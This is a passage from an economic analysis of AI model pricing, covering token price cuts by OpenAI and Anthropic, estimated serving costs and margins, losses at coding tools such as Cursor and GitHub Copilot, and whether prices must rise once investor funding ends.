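| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 | $31 |
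| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 million | $1,201 | $13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 million | $859 | $11 |

Opus cost almost three times as much per token as GPT-5.1 but only 1.7 times as much for the finished work.

List prices per token can understate a price cut. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists a price per token 20 percent below that of Opus 5, but estimates that typical work costs about 40 percent less, because the new model uses fewer tokens and the price of stored input fell by 60 percent. OpenAI halved the token price of its mid-sized Terra model in October, and *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026), by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports OpenAI's claim that the cost per task on one professional test fell to about a third of what it was. List prices can also hide an increase, as with Opus 4.7, which split the same text into more tokens.

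The price of stored input matters most for coding agents. With Fable 5.1, that price fell by 75 percent, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf estimates this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use, which would be true only if stored input made up nearly the whole bill. With the mix of tokens SemiAnalysis recorded in its coding work, the average price falls by about 35 percent, from $1.97 to $1.29 per million tokens. The lower price is still more than four times the estimated cost of serving the open-weight Kimi K3 on chips at half utilization.

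### Falling costs or a price war

Both labs say the price cuts came from efficiency gains. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced an 80 percent price cut for Luna, reports that the larger Sol model rewrote some of the company's software and helped reduce its own serving cost by 20 percent. Other experiments improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

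Those two gains can't explain an 80 percent price cut. If they were separate and both applied to Luna, its serving cost fell by about 30 percent. The new price would then cover that cost only if Luna's serving margin had been above 71 percent before the cut. OpenAI reportedly earned a compute margin of about 70 percent in October 2025, so Luna's new price may have been roughly equal to its serving cost. The price could still have been above cost, because OpenAI mentions other savings without giving figures, and Luna may have been unusually profitable before the cut.

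Competition is a likely reason for the rest. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* also suggests that pressure from low-cost Chinese companies may have played a part. The small DeepSeek V4 Flash had launched in April at 14 cents per million tokens for input and 28 cents for output. For the coding mix above, GPT-6 Luna now costs about 2 cents per million tokens and V4 Flash about 1.6 cents at its launch price, so OpenAI has nearly matched DeepSeek's price but not undercut it.

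Sol's price has also moved much closer to plausible serving costs. The same mix cost $1.00 per million tokens on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and 30 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September. Serving Kimi K3 cost an estimated 14 to 27 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips in August, and much less on the newer GB300. OpenAI probably still makes money on each Sol token if it uses the newer chips or if Sol is smaller than Kimi K3, but the gap between price and estimated cost is now small enough that a large error in the estimate could change that conclusion.

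An earlier price cut did not hurt Anthropic's finances. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* reports the cut, which took place in November 2025. Anthropic's compute spending then fell from about $1.47 per dollar of revenue in that quarter to 72 cents in the next. Part of the improvement came from spreading training costs over more sales, but the ratio would normally have worsened if the company had relied on investors to fund the lower price.

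Anthropic estimates that its 2026 price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, as Nolan reports. That is slightly more than its operating loss for the quarter. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47, and the adjusted operating margin would have been about 3 points higher than the reported 15 percent. The true effect was probably smaller, since lower prices encourage use. But Anthropic cut Fable's price for stored input only in the last month of the quarter and released Opus 5.5 nine days before the quarter ended, so much more of the effect will appear in the fourth quarter.

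In theory, a company can use low prices to make a competitor look like a bad investment, one of the strategies Wansley and Weinstein describe. OpenAI released the cheaper Terra on October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. But there is no evidence that OpenAI priced Terra below cost, and both labs released models so often that such coincidences were likely. If OpenAI wanted to deter Anthropic's investors, it failed, because they bought more than $90 billion of shares the next month.

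### When a coding tool pays the difference

Companies that resell access to models can lose money even when the labs do not. A coding tool such as Cursor buys tokens from a lab and may sell them to programmers for a flat monthly fee. Unlike the lab, it pays close to the API price for each token, so a heavy user can cost it more than the fee.

As an illustration, a programmer pays the tool $20 a month and uses tokens with an API price of $60, which cost the lab $15 to serve:

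| | Receives | Pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | $20 | $60 | −$40 |
| Lab | $60 | $15 | +$45 |
| **Both together** | **$20** | **$15** | **+$5** |

The tool's investors pay $40 to keep this customer, but the customer's fee already covers the lab's cost of serving the tokens, so the investors' money ends up as the lab's margin. The two companies combined would lose money only if the customer used more than $80 worth of tokens. A tool's losses show that its own price was too low for that customer, not that the lab sold tokens below cost.

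Microsoft had the money to cover losses on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from its subsidiary GitHub. In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal cited an unnamed person who said Microsoft had lost an average of more than $20 per user per month early that year on a $10 monthly plan, and that some users cost it as much as $80 a month. In June 2025 GitHub began to enforce monthly limits on requests to the more expensive models and to charge 4 cents for each extra request. Cursor made a similar change that month, replacing the 500 fast requests in its $20 plan with $20 worth of model use at API prices. It later apologized and offered refunds after some customers received unexpected bills.

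These changes raised prices for heavy users and look much like the end of Uber's subsidies. The price of comparable tokens was falling at the time, so someone else had been covering part of the cost of serving these customers. Cursor can also pay the labs less by using its own model, Composer 2.5. Sacra reports that this model builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which lets Cursor pay for chips instead of a lab's API prices.

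Anthropic tried to limit a related use of its own subscriptions. From June 15, 2026, use through other companies' programs would have drawn on a separate credit of $20 to $200 a month, depending on the subscription, instead of the subscriber's ordinary limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that the company paused the change shortly before it was due and said it wanted to fit the plan better to how people worked. The pause let heavy users keep their discount, at least for a time.

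### Whether prices must rise when funding ends

Many people expect token prices to rise as Uber's fares did. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* called AI use "partially subsidized" and predicted that the subsidy would end under scrutiny from public shareholders. It advised businesses to avoid long contracts and consider using several models.

Anthropic has so far lowered its API prices rather than raised them. Between its confidential filing in June and its listing on November 19, the company kept Sonnet at its launch price and cut the prices of Opus and of stored input on Fable. Ten days before the listing, it cut Fable's price by another 20 percent (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), which put Fable 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

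This timing doesn't disprove venture predation, which predicts low prices until the early investors have sold their shares. The better evidence against it is still that Anthropic's average sale covers its serving cost. Neither lab has run short of money, so nobody has seen what they would do without it.

A lab that needs more money also can't set its prices freely. On an adjusted basis, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. To cover that spending through prices alone, it would have to more than double them without losing any customers. For the coding mix, GPT-6.1 Sol would then cost about 63 cents per million tokens, compared with about 50 cents for Kimi K3 from the average independent host.

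Many developers can switch to another model by changing one setting, according to Woolf. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a critic of AI spending who considered some open models just as good. Customers also leave for other reasons. Spellbook, which reviews contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

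Open-weight models also make predatory pricing less likely to work. The strategy depends on driving rivals out and then raising prices, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep selling access to it after its developer fails. A lab that raised its prices would immediately face competition from these hosts, which have no training costs to recover.

This protection works best for abilities that open models already have. Investors also fund most of the training behind new open models, and Zhipu still spends more than twice its revenue on research. If funding stopped everywhere, today's models would remain cheap, but fewer companies could afford to train a rival to the leading lab's next model. That lab could then charge more for abilities nobody else offered. A chip shortage could also raise prices regardless of what investors did, as the 40 percent rise in H100 rents showed.

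Investors in the labs have reason to fear that prices will stay low. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, says in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war reduces the labs' ability to profit from their models. An analyst at Morningstar thinks Anthropic can cope if use grows faster than prices fall. Woolf cites data from Vercel, whose service passes developers' requests to many models, in which the average cost per token in October was 43 percent of its April level. Total spending still rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Some of the fall in average cost came from customers choosing cheaper models, so it overstates the price cuts on any one model.

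### Cheap tokens and better models

When investors stop funding a lab, the effect depends on whether their money was paying for a low price or a better product. The invented lab described at the start has revenue of 100 and costs of 125, and investors cover the loss of 25. If they stop, the lab could raise its prices by 25 percent, which would close the gap if every customer stayed. If a quarter of its paying customers left, revenue would fall to about 94 and the lab would still lose 22.5. Cutting the training budget from 50 to 25 would balance the accounts immediately without changing the price.

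Its customers would wait longer for the next model, though, and the lab might fall behind rivals that could still raise money. A lab that priced below its serving cost would not have this option, because it would lose money on every sale even if it did no training.

Investors' money at the frontier labs has mostly gone into improving the product, through research and computing for new models. Customers benefit because the same monthly fee or token price buys a more capable model than it did a year earlier. Wansley and Weinstein make a similar distinction when they criticize Uber's backers. They regret that billions of dollars went into cheap rides, and they list artificial intelligence among the advances that venture capital could fund instead.
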